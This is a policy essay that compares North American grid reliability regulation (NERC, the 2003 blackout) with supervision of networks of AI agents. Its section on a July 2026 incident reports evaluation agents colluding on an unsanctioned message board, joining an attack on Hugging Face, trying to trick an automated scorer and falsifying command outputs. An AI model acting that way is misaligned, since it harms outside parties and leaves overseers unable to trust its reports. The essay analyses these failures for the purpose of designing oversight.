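# The Electric Reliability Organization as a Model for Supervising Networks of AI Agents

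## How a power grid fails, and what the 2003 blackout showed

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for the high-voltage power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US agency, oversees NERC and approves its rules and penalties. Under US law, NERC is the country's electric reliability organization (ERO). The companies it regulates own separate plants and lines but share one network, so a mistake in one control room can cause a blackout several states away. That makes NERC a possible model for supervising AI agents, which are software systems built on AI models that act through tools with limited human direction. Agents run by different companies also form a network that no single operator controls when they exchange messages, tasks or payments.

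NERC got its legal powers only in 2005, after four decades of voluntary coordination and the 2003 blackout, which hit an area of about 50 million people. How a grid works helps explain both the delay and the blackout.

### One machine with many owners

An interconnection is a grid whose generators run in step at the same frequency. According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), North America has four: the Eastern, Western, Texas and Québec interconnections. The Eastern covers roughly the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada. Only a few small direct-current links join the four. Nearly 3,500 utility organisations run the system, which serves more than 334 million people.

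Battery capacity is growing fast, but grids still store little of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce power at the moment customers use it. Operators also have little control over the route alternating current takes. It divides among all available paths, with more flowing along those with lower impedance (opposition to the current). Power sold from Tennessee to Ontario therefore flows partly over the lines of an Ohio company that has no part in the sale.

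Frequency, nominally 60 cycles a second, shows whether generation matches demand. It rises when generation exceeds demand, because the generators speed up, and drops when generation falls short. Because the generators turn together, operators a thousand miles apart see nearly the same reading. Large deviations can damage turbine blades, and an extreme drop triggers under-frequency load shedding, which automatically disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

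Equipment fails without warning, so operators keep a safety margin. The N-1 rule requires them to run the system so that it would survive the loss of its single most important generator or line. After a real loss, they must work out the new worst case and prepare for that too. In 2003 they had 30 minutes to do so, cutting off customers as a last resort, according to the *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. A few areas keep enough margin for two simultaneous losses, for instance where a single lightning strike could take out two lines on the same towers.

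A cascade begins when that margin has gone. A line drops out, its power shifts at once to the lines that remain, and some of those overload. What happens next depends on protective relays, the devices that open a line's circuit breakers when they detect a fault. The commonest type divides voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers voltage and raises current, so Z, the ratio of voltage to current, drops sharply and the relay opens the line. But a line with no fault can also show low voltage and high current when it is heavily overloaded in a weak part of the grid. If Z falls far enough, the relay disconnects that line too, and its load shifts to neighbouring lines. Generators have their own protection and disconnect in the same way, so devices that each protect their own equipment can together bring down the system.

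### Rules without penalties

*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces organised coordination to 1962, when utilities formed an informal committee to write voluntary "operating guides" for their linked systems. After the 1965 blackout cut off about 30 million people in the Northeast and Ontario, the Federal Power Commission recommended a firmer arrangement. In 1968 the industry formed the National Electric Reliability Council, NERC's predecessor, which turned criteria submitted by its member bodies into common ones. The council was more firmly organised than the committee, but compliance depended on peer pressure and on each company's interest in having neighbouring utilities operate carefully.

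That interest was real, and for a long time the arrangement suited an industry in which each utility owned the plants and lines and served the customers in one territory. Competition changed the incentives, because by the late 1990s independent producers and power traders were using the same wires as the old utilities, and a company that paid for spare margin was also protecting its rivals. A Department of Energy task force convened in January 1997 concluded that reliability rules had to become mandatory and enforceable. Of the 28 recommendations in its 1998 final report, 15 dealt with turning the council into a self-regulating body with real authority. The council's own panel reached much the same view in December 1997. It wanted power to set and enforce standards, independent governance, federal oversight, and self-regulation so that the people writing the rules would understand the equipment.

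### 14 August 2003

The day was hot but not extreme. Demand in the Ohio territory of FirstEnergy, the utility group at the centre of the blackout, peaked at 12,165 megawatts (MW), below the record of 13,299 MW. Investigators later modelled the grid as it stood just before 15:05 and found that it could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible losses.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the reliability coordinator that monitored the regional grid for FirstEnergy, was already working without its main tools. At about 12:15 its state estimator, the software that turns meter readings into a consistent picture of the grid, began producing results outside acceptable error because nobody had linked the status of one Indiana line to the model. While tracing the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes. He fixed the fault but forgot to switch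 the trigger back on before going to lunch. Staff discovered the omission at about 14:40, but by then a line in the area of a neighbouring coordinator, PJM, had tripped (disconnected automatically), and MISO's model still showed it in service. The estimator and the program that tests the effect of the next equipment loss were not fully working again until 16:04.

FirstEnergy lost a 597 MW generator on Lake Erie at 13:31. It replaced the power with imports, which put more load on the lines into Cleveland, but it did not study what a further loss would do. At 14:14 its alarm software stalled. The server running the software failed at 14:41, and the program moved to the backup server still stalled. The backup failed at 14:54. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem. They never asked the control room whether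 the alarms were working. The alarms were still down, and for more than an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was happening.

In that hour FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines. Current heats a line and makes it sag, but the investigators blamed the losses on trees that had grown into space the company should have kept clear. The fourth line in the table had no electrical fault.

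| Time | Line | Load when it tripped, as share of emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star-South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis-Star | about 120% | Relay responding to overload |

Outsiders repeatedly called FirstEnergy about signs of trouble. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south, reported a brief trip on the Star-South Canton line, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm and did not pursue the report. AEP called again at 15:19. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage swings and at 15:46 warned that his unit would soon go offline. At 15:56 a FirstEnergy operator still blamed the neighbouring utility, saying, "AEP must have lost some major stuff." The few control-room charts that still worked showed mainly frequency,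 which did not reveal the problem. Even the loss of the Sammis-Star line moved the Eastern Interconnection's frequency by only 0.02 cycles a second, because the interconnection had enough power and the trouble was in the transmission routes to Cleveland.

AEP saw that a line would overload and at 15:35 asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power trades. Such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to work, and the line went out of service six minutes later. The cut would have done little anyway, since the line was mostly feeding local customers. The investigators' modelling indicated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the blackout. That was about 22% of the area's load, a drastic cut for an operator who thinks the day is normal, but only about 2.4% of the load eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for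 disconnecting these customers and did not try to do it manually.

As the higher-voltage lines failed, their power shifted onto the 138-kilovolt network, where sixteen lines eventually failed and customers using about 600 MW lost power. Those failures pushed load back onto the higher-voltage Sammis-Star line. Its current rose to 120% of the line's rating, and the voltage at its Star end fell to 90.8% of normal, so the ratio of voltage to current was about a quarter lower than at rated current and normal voltage. A "zone 3" relay, a backup meant to detect faults well beyond the end of the line, registered this as a distant short circuit and opened the breakers.

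Over the next five minutes, zone 3 relays and others set to behave like them tripped another thirteen important lines. The loss of a line in western Ohio at 16:09:06 raised the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's territory from 200 MW to 2,300 MW. From 16:10:36 the paths across Michigan disconnected as well, and power surged the long way round Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, to reach Detroit and Cleveland. Relays then cut those routes. By 16:10:46 the northeastern United States and eastern Ontario formed an island, a separated piece of grid that must balance its own supply and demand. It had too little generation to do so and broke into smaller islands. Some of these reached a balance, and most of New England kept its power. Québec, which was connected to its neighbours almost entirely by direct-current links, was barely affected.

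By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The outage cut off 61,800 MW of demand in eight states and Ontario, and parts of the United States waited four days for power. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### The rules that were broken, and the one that did not exist

NERC's investigators found seven violations of its voluntary policies. FirstEnergy committed four. It did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line, warn its neighbours, or use its analysis tools to assess the system, and its monitoring equipment did not alert its operators. MISO committed two, by not notifying other coordinators and by using out-of-date data for real-time work. The seventh was that MISO and PJM lacked a joint procedure for handling problems near their common boundary.

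Nobody could fine anyone for this, and companies did not even have to fix the faults that an audit found. MISO had even less power over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO authority over it as its coordinator. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force held that MISO should have issued orders anyway. The Task Force considered mandatory, enforceable standards the most important of its 46 recommendations and wrote that such standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout.

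The "might" is warranted because NERC had no standard for trimming trees along transmission lines, and FirstEnergy's five-year trimming cycle was ordinary industry practice. Strict enforcement of the existing rules would not have made the company trim the trees sooner. The threat of a fine also can't make an operator respond to a line failure he doesn't know about. Penalties would have had to influence decisions made months earlier about buying a working alarm system or training staff for emergencies. That is plausible, but the investigators could not model it. The rules were also vague because the industry's own members drafted them and voted on them. Making the rules legally binding would have done little good without an outside body that had the power to demand better wording.

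### Why the law took until 2005

NERC led the drafting of a reliability law in the late 1990s, years before the blackout. The disputes of 1998 and 1999 were over how to divide authority between Washington and the states and what role regional bodies should have. On 1 February 1999 NERC's board approved compromise wording that private utilities, public power companies, rural cooperatives, large consumers and even Enron supported. But the wording was part of larger bills to restructure the electricity industry. According to First and Faugust, Congress adopted none of those bills, and the blackout supplied the political momentum for the law. Two years after the blackout, in August 2005, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which put the NERC text into federal law almost word for word as section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

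### Ecosystem supervision

The relays are the best argument for the kind of oversight that NERC now represents. Every zone 3 relay that helped spread the blackout operated according to its settings. An inspector who visited the owners one by one could have passed each device and missed the danger, which lay in how the settings combined across company boundaries. Ecosystem supervision means overseeing how different firms' systems interact, as distinct from overseeing each firm. The two overlap, since a good inspection of FirstEnergy might have caught its dead alarms, but no inspection of that company alone would have explained why New York lost power.

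Finance has the better-known models of supervision. Bank regulators watch for losses that spread between institutions, and securities regulators rely on self-regulatory bodies, such as stock exchanges, that register firms and punish misconduct. NERC's designers borrowed heavily from the securities bodies in the late 1990s. A grid body adds rules about machines, covering how much margin to hold, when a device should disconnect, and what data one control room must send another. Those rules are closer to the questions that agents run by different companies would raise, provided that failures spread between agents roughly as they do between transmission lines.

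## Whether networks of AI agents fail as grids do

Some failures in networks of AI agents resemble grid failures more closely than others. In a grid cascade, failed lines shift their load onto working ones. AI agents exchange text, such as data, answers and instructions, and mostly don't take on load from one another. One agent may fail because it accepts something false or malicious from another, or two may fail together because both depend on a service that stops working. Overloads occur in the data centres that run the agents.

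### Services that many agents share

An agent may use one company's model, in a second company's data centre, over a third company's network. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only well-resourced companies can afford to train the best ones. Those agents would share the models' biases and security holes. This could lead to common-mode failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a component or flaw.

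OpenAI described a clear case in an incident write-up. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system did routine work on more network devices than intended and removed routes that carried traffic within and between the provider's regions. ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models had errors or delays. A second disruption came when the provider's automatic defences against flooding attacks switched on in additional regions. In the 2003 blackout, protective relays also added to the disruption.

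The closest parallel to an electrical overload occurred on 14 July 2026, when a configuration change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on part of the available capacity and requests failed or timed out. Staff reversed the change, and service recovered after about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). An overloaded web service is usually much easier to restore than a grid, where operators have to restart power stations in sequence while keeping supply and demand balanced.

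On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages in the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that was over by 9:16. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its affected "compute partners", so other companies were evidently using the same site. Public information did not confirm a common cause, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), so the outages can't be counted as a proven common-mode failure.

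An AI provider's outage can also disrupt the companies that depend on it. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* recorded that Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its problems on the Grok and Claude faults. The N-1 rule would require a service like Cursor to keep working after the loss of any one supplier, but in this case two failed together.

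Hidden links between suppliers can make them much more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose two suppliers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently. Both are then down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If both also rely on a data centre that is down 0.1% of the time, that adds nearly nine hours a year. A customer can't work this out without knowing which data centres and networks its suppliers use.

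### Errors and instructions that pass between agents

Errors can build up even when each agent does a tolerable job. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles and answered the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate was constant, each rewrite reduced the share by about 6%, which a reviewer checking a single rewrite might well accept. Both models are now old, so the method is more useful than the percentages.

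People also garble messages, but a colleague may question a strange result. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent built on a language model typically accepts flawed input as a valid premise for its own work. How far the error then travels depends partly on how many other agents each one talks to. If an agent passes an error to k neighbours and each adopts it with probability p, the expected number of new adopters is:

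R = k × p

While most agents are still unaffected, the error tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if it is below.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) tested how an error spreads through small networks of agents running the model grok-4.3, with 36 tasks on each of three network shapes. In every shape, a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the error, so the average number of adopters rose with the number of links, from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. The one-third rate does not measure how gullible the model is, because the experimenters showed the model a rule about the source's reliability and it followed the rule in all 420 decisions. The experiment suggests that giving agents fewer links, or making them check more before they accept a claim, could limit the spread of errors.

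The starting point matters too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) represents a group of agents as a matrix of who influences whom. In the early stage of a cascade, errors grow mainly along the matrix's principal eigenvector, written u₁, which in effect gives each agent a score that is high if its neighbours also score highly. The most dangerous place for an error to start is the agent with the highest score:

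v* = argmaxᵥ [u₁]ᵥ

In a system where one supervisor directs several workers, the supervisor is the agent whose errors spread most widely. An error planted in the supervisor caused 100% system-wide failure in LangGraph, a toolkit for building groups of agents. An error planted in a worker could spread widely only if the supervisor adopted it. The supervisor is easy to find when one team has built the whole system, but when the agents belong to different companies, nobody has a full record of how they are connected.

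Malicious instructions can travel by the same routes. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to one million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would reach a million.

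Contagion of this kind calls for a different response than an electrical cascade does. Disconnecting an overloaded line may make things worse, but disconnecting a compromised agent keeps it from passing a bad instruction to others. Disconnecting an agent or service that others depend on, however, can cause a new outage.

### The July 2026 incident

In the largest documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging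 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. On 11 July hundreds of agents switched from other work to the attack on Hugging Face. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% of them quickly joined. In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

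OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation to the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

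The final cascade of the 2003 blackout took about seven minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. The July incident lasted days, and people could have stopped it if they had seen it. The incident looks more like the hour before the cascade, when FirstEnergy's alarms had failed and outsiders noticed trouble first. But once the attack began, it drew in hundreds of agents within hours, so a weekly review of logs would have been too slow.

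The 90% figure may partly reflect the agents' shared model rather than contagion. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimated in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The primary model was an internal one. Many copies of one model, facing similar tasks and reading the same board, might make the same choice without much persuasion. The message board clearly mattered, since it gave the agents information and shared tools they would not otherwise have had. It is hard to tell how much of the rush to join came from the messages and how much from the shared model.

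The incident is also weaker evidence about networks that span several companies. One company ran all the agents, and it ran them without the safeguards it uses on its public products. METR's researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their remit did not include assessing OpenAI's safeguards. Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why, so the fall in activity doesn't prove that any safeguard worked.

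### What the differences cost

Generation and demand must balance on a grid, but networks of AI agents have no equivalent total to balance, so they have no single reading like frequency that could trigger automatic disconnection. Message volume, spending, error rates and attempts to reach outside systems would each reveal some failures and miss others. Frequency alone is not enough on a grid either. It barely moved while Ohio's lines were failing in 2003, and operators needed voltages and line flows as well. Engineers broadly agree on what a safe voltage is, but there is no accepted safe rate of messages between agents.

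The lack of settled equations for networks of agents is more serious. Grid engineers can calculate how power will redistribute after a given loss, and the N-1 rule depends on that calculation. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes a step towards an equivalent with a model called REPA, which measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the results to predict how errors spread through the system. Its experiments support predictions of relative strength, which could help a designer choose between two arrangements but fall well short of certifying that a network would survive its worst single failure. A developer can also change an agent's responses overnight by updating the model. A rule-maker would therefore have to rely on tests and drills, and repeat them after major updates.

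AI agents are also harder to identify than power stations. A power station takes years to build and stays where it is, so NERC can keep a register of the companies responsible. Anyone with access to a model can quickly start thousands of agents, and the agents on the July message board chose their own names. A register of individual agents would soon be out of date. A register of the companies or people responsible for them might stay accurate longer, but it would miss operators who use anonymous accounts.

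Unlike relays, agents can also adapt to the rules and change their behavior when they expect an inspection. In July the agents spent most of their effort making illegitimate solutions look legitimate, to get past a check that OpenAI had never switched on. METR found falsified command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although those it saw were small tests. Grid enforcement relies heavily on records that the regulated company keeps. For agents, such records would have to be stored where the agents can't alter them.

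A power grid has clear boundaries. Québec's direct-current links largely kept the 2003 blackout from spreading into the province, and the law can define a bulk-power system by what the equipment does. Agents, by contrast, use the ordinary internet, and their connections change from day to day. Hammond and colleagues point out that a single model update could inadvertently connect or disconnect a vast number of agents and applications. Rules that covered only the members of a defined network would not have covered Hugging Face, which was harmed by an OpenAI evaluation it had no part in.

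Competition also gives AI companies less reason to warn each other or share data about faults, since one may gain customers while another is down. Power companies compete too, but a generator that profits from a rival's outage still needs a stable grid to sell its power. AI companies depend less on shared infrastructure, except where they use the same cloud or network provider, so voluntary warnings are an unreliable basis for supervision.

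### How much weight the comparison can bear

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser writing for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls the NERC arrangement "a good model for AI". His argument is mainly political. He says an industry body would bring technical expertise and might win approval from a Congress that would reject a new regulator. He also cites CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty software update led to mass flight cancellations at Delta, and expects it to escape most of the legal consequences. That is a reason to regulate the companies that make software as well as those that use it, whether or not agents fail as transmission lines do.

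The better technical argument comes from the zone 3 relays, which worked as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across the grid. Hammond and colleagues observe that an AI system can do the same across a network. No single company has the access or the incentive to examine the connections between companies.

However, grid rules are workable in large part because of the grid's physics and fixed equipment. A body that copied NERC's standards without measurable limits or known owners would write rules that nobody could test. There is also little direct evidence that failures cascade between different companies' agents. Most of the experiments used small groups of agents built by one team, and better containment at OpenAI alone would probably have prevented the July attack. Covino concedes that the grid's self-regulation took decades to develop.

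That last objection is weaker than it seems, because better tree-trimming at FirstEnergy alone would probably have prevented the 2003 blackout. A rule for one company and a rule for the network can both be worth having. On present evidence, the comparison between grids and networks of AI agents is fairly strong for shared services, where engineers can measure capacity and trace dependencies, but much weaker for contagion between agents. NERC's list of tasks seems to transfer better than the content of its standards.

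| Likeness | Difference | Consequence for a rule-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Many companies depend on shared infrastructure | Customers often can't see which data centres and networks their suppliers share | Require providers to disclose common dependencies, and test for the loss of a shared one |
| A failure harms companies that did not cause it | The network has no clear edge, and a victim may be outside it | Base duties on what an operator's agents can reach, and protect outsiders too |
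| Trouble can spread before people respond | No single signal works like frequency | Monitor several signals and set automatic limits on activity |
| Parts that each pass inspection can fail in combination | No settled equations predict the result, and model updates change it | Test connected systems, and repeat the tests after major updates |
| Disconnection is a basic protection | It removes a source of contagion but can cut off services that others need | Separate the power to isolate an agent from the power to shut down a shared service |
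| Supervision depends on identifying who is responsible and on honest records | Agents are cheap to copy, can act anonymously and may alter records | Register operators, and keep records where agents can't change them |
| Competitors need warnings from one another | An operator may gain from a rival's failure | Make incident reports compulsory and send them to a neutral body |

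## Giving an industry body legal authority

NERC is a private, non-profit corporation with the same tax status as a business league (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, 2024). Its reliability standards become binding under federal law when FERC approves them. They apply to the users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. A private body would need a similar source of authority to bind AI companies that had not agreed to follow its rules.

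### What Congress asked for

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act does not name NERC. As printed in the U.S. Code (2014), it let any person apply to become the electric reliability organization and let FERC certify only one, so companies can't shop around for a lenient regulator. The applicant had to be able to write and enforce standards that provide "an adequate level of reliability". First and Faugust set out the other conditions:

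- The body must be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the system, while giving stakeholders fair representation and keeping its decisions balanced.
- It must divide reasonable dues, fees and charges equitably among the end users of electricity.
- It must have fair and impartial procedures for imposing penalties.
- It must give public notice, take comments, follow due process and balance the interests at stake when it develops standards.
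- It must take steps to gain recognition in Canada and Mexico.

The body is expected to be independent of the utilities and also to represent them, and these demands conflict. It would lack the utilities' engineers if it had no ties to them, but if it simply represented them, only the power to fine would distinguish it from the old voluntary council. NERC let the industry draft and vote on standards, but put it under a board whose members had no current industry ties.

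NERC also took an appeals process from the securities bodies that served as its model, such as the National Association of Securities Dealers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public agency that oversees those bodies, can amend their rules. FERC, which supervises NERC, can approve a standard, send it back or direct NERC to write one, but it can't change the text itself.

### From application to certification

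Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the implementing rule. FERC issued the rule, Order No. 672, on 3 February 2006, one day before the deadline. The order set out how a body could become certified and how it would submit its standards and penalties to FERC for review. Under the regulations (FERC, 2007), applicants had 60 days to apply. NERC applied in April, and FERC certified it in July, less than a year after the law passed.

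According to Macey and colleagues, the outcome was never in much doubt, though some people in the industry wondered whether an organisation used to gentle consensus-building could enforce anything. Rick Sergel, NERC's president at the time, replied, "If you want us to be a dictator, we can be a dictator."

The speed is a slightly misleading guide for other fields, because NERC had spent the late 1990s preparing for the job. First and Faugust describe how NERC set up a committee on its future in August 1997 and within a year had produced a new corporate design, a model for an independent board, a drafting process and an enforcement programme. It also had decades of voluntary standards to submit. FERC was less prepared, since it had mainly regulated energy markets and had to create an Office of Electric Reliability. Even so, FERC took only about eighteen months to set up the office, write the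 rule, certify NERC and approve the initial standards. A field with no existing body or accepted practices would have much more preparation to do.

### Money, trustees and regions

NERC gets its money from the utilities that serve customers rather than from an annual appropriation by Congress. It submits a business plan and budget to FERC each year and, once FERC approves them, charges the utilities broadly in proportion to the electricity their customers use. The utilities pass the cost on. Alcoa, an aluminium producer and a very large buyer of power, challenged this way of dividing the cost, but a federal appeals court upheld FERC's orders in 2009. Because the charge is compulsory, a company that dislikes a standard can't retaliate by withholding its dues. Approving the budget also gives FERC some influence over NERC's priorities.

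Twelve trustees governed NERC when Macey and colleagues examined it. They included former engineers and consultants, former chief executives of electric and water utilities, a former executive of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority and a former president of one of NERC's regional bodies. The Member Representatives Committee, which has two representatives from each of ten industry sectors, elects the trustees. The board is independent in that its members do not currently work for the companies they regulate, but those companies' representatives choose them, often from people who have spent their careers in the industry. The trustees can approve or reject a proposed standard but can't amend it.

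NERC delegates monitoring and enforcement to Regional Entities, which handle most of the contact with individual companies and may also propose standards for their own areas. There were eight at first, which largely grew out of the old voluntary regional councils. Two later gave up the role, and the remaining six took over supervision of their companies. FERC approved these changes in 2018 and 2019. A Regional Entity must meet the same statutory conditions as NERC, except that Congress allowed more flexibility in the make-up of its board. FERC approves each delegation agreement and can modify it.

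FERC also approves NERC's procedural rules and the bylaws of NERC and the Regional Entities, hears appeals from their enforcement decisions, and can audit NERC. These are substantial formal powers, and the debate over NERC is mostly about whether they are enough, given that the industry drafts the standards.

### The same standards in Canada

FERC has no authority in Canada, though the Eastern and Western interconnections both cross the border. In August 2005, before FERC had certified a reliability organisation, a joint working group of the two governments published principles for one that could operate in both countries. The principles called for trustees from both countries, a fair division of costs and consultation with authorities on each side while standards were being developed. Macey and colleagues report that NERC and the relevant Regional Entities signed memoranda of understanding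 with all the provincial utility regulators between 2006 and 2018.

The memoranda recognise NERC's role, but each province gives the standards their legal force. In British Columbia and Québec, for example, the provincial energy regulator adopts them under provincial law. A Québec utility that breaks a standard answers to that regulator, and FERC has no part in the case. Mexico's regulator similarly wrote NERC standards into the national grid code, and some of the western Regional Entity's standards apply to the state-owned utility in northern Baja California.

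Governments can therefore adopt the same technical rule without accepting one another's authority, which seems easier when a private body wrote the rule than when a foreign agency did. But each government can move at its own pace, so different versions of a standard may be in force on the two sides of the border for a while.

### How far a private body can share in public power

The US Constitution gives federal lawmaking power to Congress, and the courts allow private bodies only a subordinate role in using it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the larger coal producers and a majority of miners could set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.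 Under these rulings, a private body may propose rules and help administer them as long as a public agency supervises it and makes the final decision.

The main question in recent cases has been how much control the agency needs. In 2020 Congress put a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and could not change one it thought unwise. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the FTC modify the Authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit declined to block it in 2024.

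In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that the amendment had fixed the problem with rulemaking, but it still objected to enforcement because the Authority could investigate and punish companies before the FTC had any say. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 rulings of the Fifth and Eighth Circuits and told both courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided days earlier. In that case, the Court allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies because the company only advised the Federal Communications Commission, which made the decisions.

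The leading securities case also concerns enforcement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), successor to the National Association of Securities Dealers, tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it and would probably have put Alpine out of business. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that this was probably unlawful and barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. It let FINRA's hearing go ahead and did not question the securities model as a whole.

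None of these cases was about NERC, but they show which parts of its arrangement are more secure and which are less. Penalties look fairly secure because section 215 gives FERC a chance to act first. A NERC penalty can't take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC, and FERC can review it on its own initiative or at the company's request, although a review does not automatically suspend the penalty.

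Standards are more open to legal challenge, because FERC lacks the power to modify them, which the Fifth Circuit found essential in 2022. NERC's defenders could answer that FERC has a broader test to apply than the FTC had. FERC asks whether a standard is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest, and it can direct NERC to address a problem that NERC would rather leave alone. That is a decent argument, but Congress would have little reason to rely on it if it set up a similar body for AI agents. It would be safer to let the supervising agency amend the body's rules and halt any serious sanction before it takes effect.

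### The case that incumbents have too much control

Macey and colleagues argue that self-regulation suited the grid of the 1960s much better than it suits today's. They draw three conditions for self-regulation to work from the academic literature. The industry must know things that an outside regulator can't easily learn, its members must have reasons to police each other, and their interests must roughly match the public's, or some form of accountability must align them. The usual example is nuclear power, where one meltdown could ruin every operator.

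Old-style utilities came reasonably close to meeting all three, partly because they could recover the cost of reliability from their customers. Competition, which had already undermined the voluntary rules, made them harder to meet. An independent generator that spends more on reliability has higher costs, so grid operators call on it less often. Utilities may also see wind, solar and storage companies as rivals, and the utilities help write the standards those companies must follow.

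Much of the critique concerns voting. In 2023 NERC's ballot body had 473 registered voters in ten segments, including 125 transmission owners, 117 generators and 105 utilities that serve customers. Large and small electricity users together had eight voters, and government bodies had three. Segments with at least ten voters carry equal weight, smaller segments carry less, and a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. A traditional utility that owns lines and power stations and also serves customers can vote in three segments, while a wind company typically votes in one. Macey and colleagues add that utilities have considerable influence over the grid operators and Regional Entities that vote in two other segments. They conclude that major utilities have a voice in as many as five segments and an effective veto.

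The arithmetic supports part of that. NERC counts each voter in a small segment as a tenth of a full segment, so with everyone voting the total weight is 7.6. If utilities carried all five segments, they would have:

(3 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 7.6 = 59%

That would be more than enough to block a standard, which takes just over a third, but too little to pass one. It assumes that the utilities vote together and win all of those segments, including the one they share with independent generators. The veto is an inference from the documented counts and voting rules, and ballot records would be needed to show how often utilities have used it.

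There is also the question of what incumbents gain from the standards once they exist. Some of the clearest examples involve companies using a neutral rule for their own purposes:

- In 2014, at the request of Wisconsin Electric, NERC certified a separate balancing authority, the operator that matches supply and demand in an area, for Michigan's Upper Peninsula. After the split, closing one of the company's coal plants would have put the new area in breach of NERC's frequency standards. Two of its coal plants therefore qualified for support payments, and neighbouring utilities complained that the company had redrawn the boundary to shift costs onto them.
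- The New England grid operator guaranteed the owner of the Mystic gas plant in Massachusetts $400 million over two years to keep it open, largely because closing it would have caused reliability problems.
- Utilities can build local transmission lines outside the regional planning process if they need them to comply with NERC standards, and so avoid competing with other developers for the work. Local projects made up almost 80% of transmission investment in the Midwestern grid operator's area from 2018 to 2020, and about two-thirds in the mid-Atlantic operator's.

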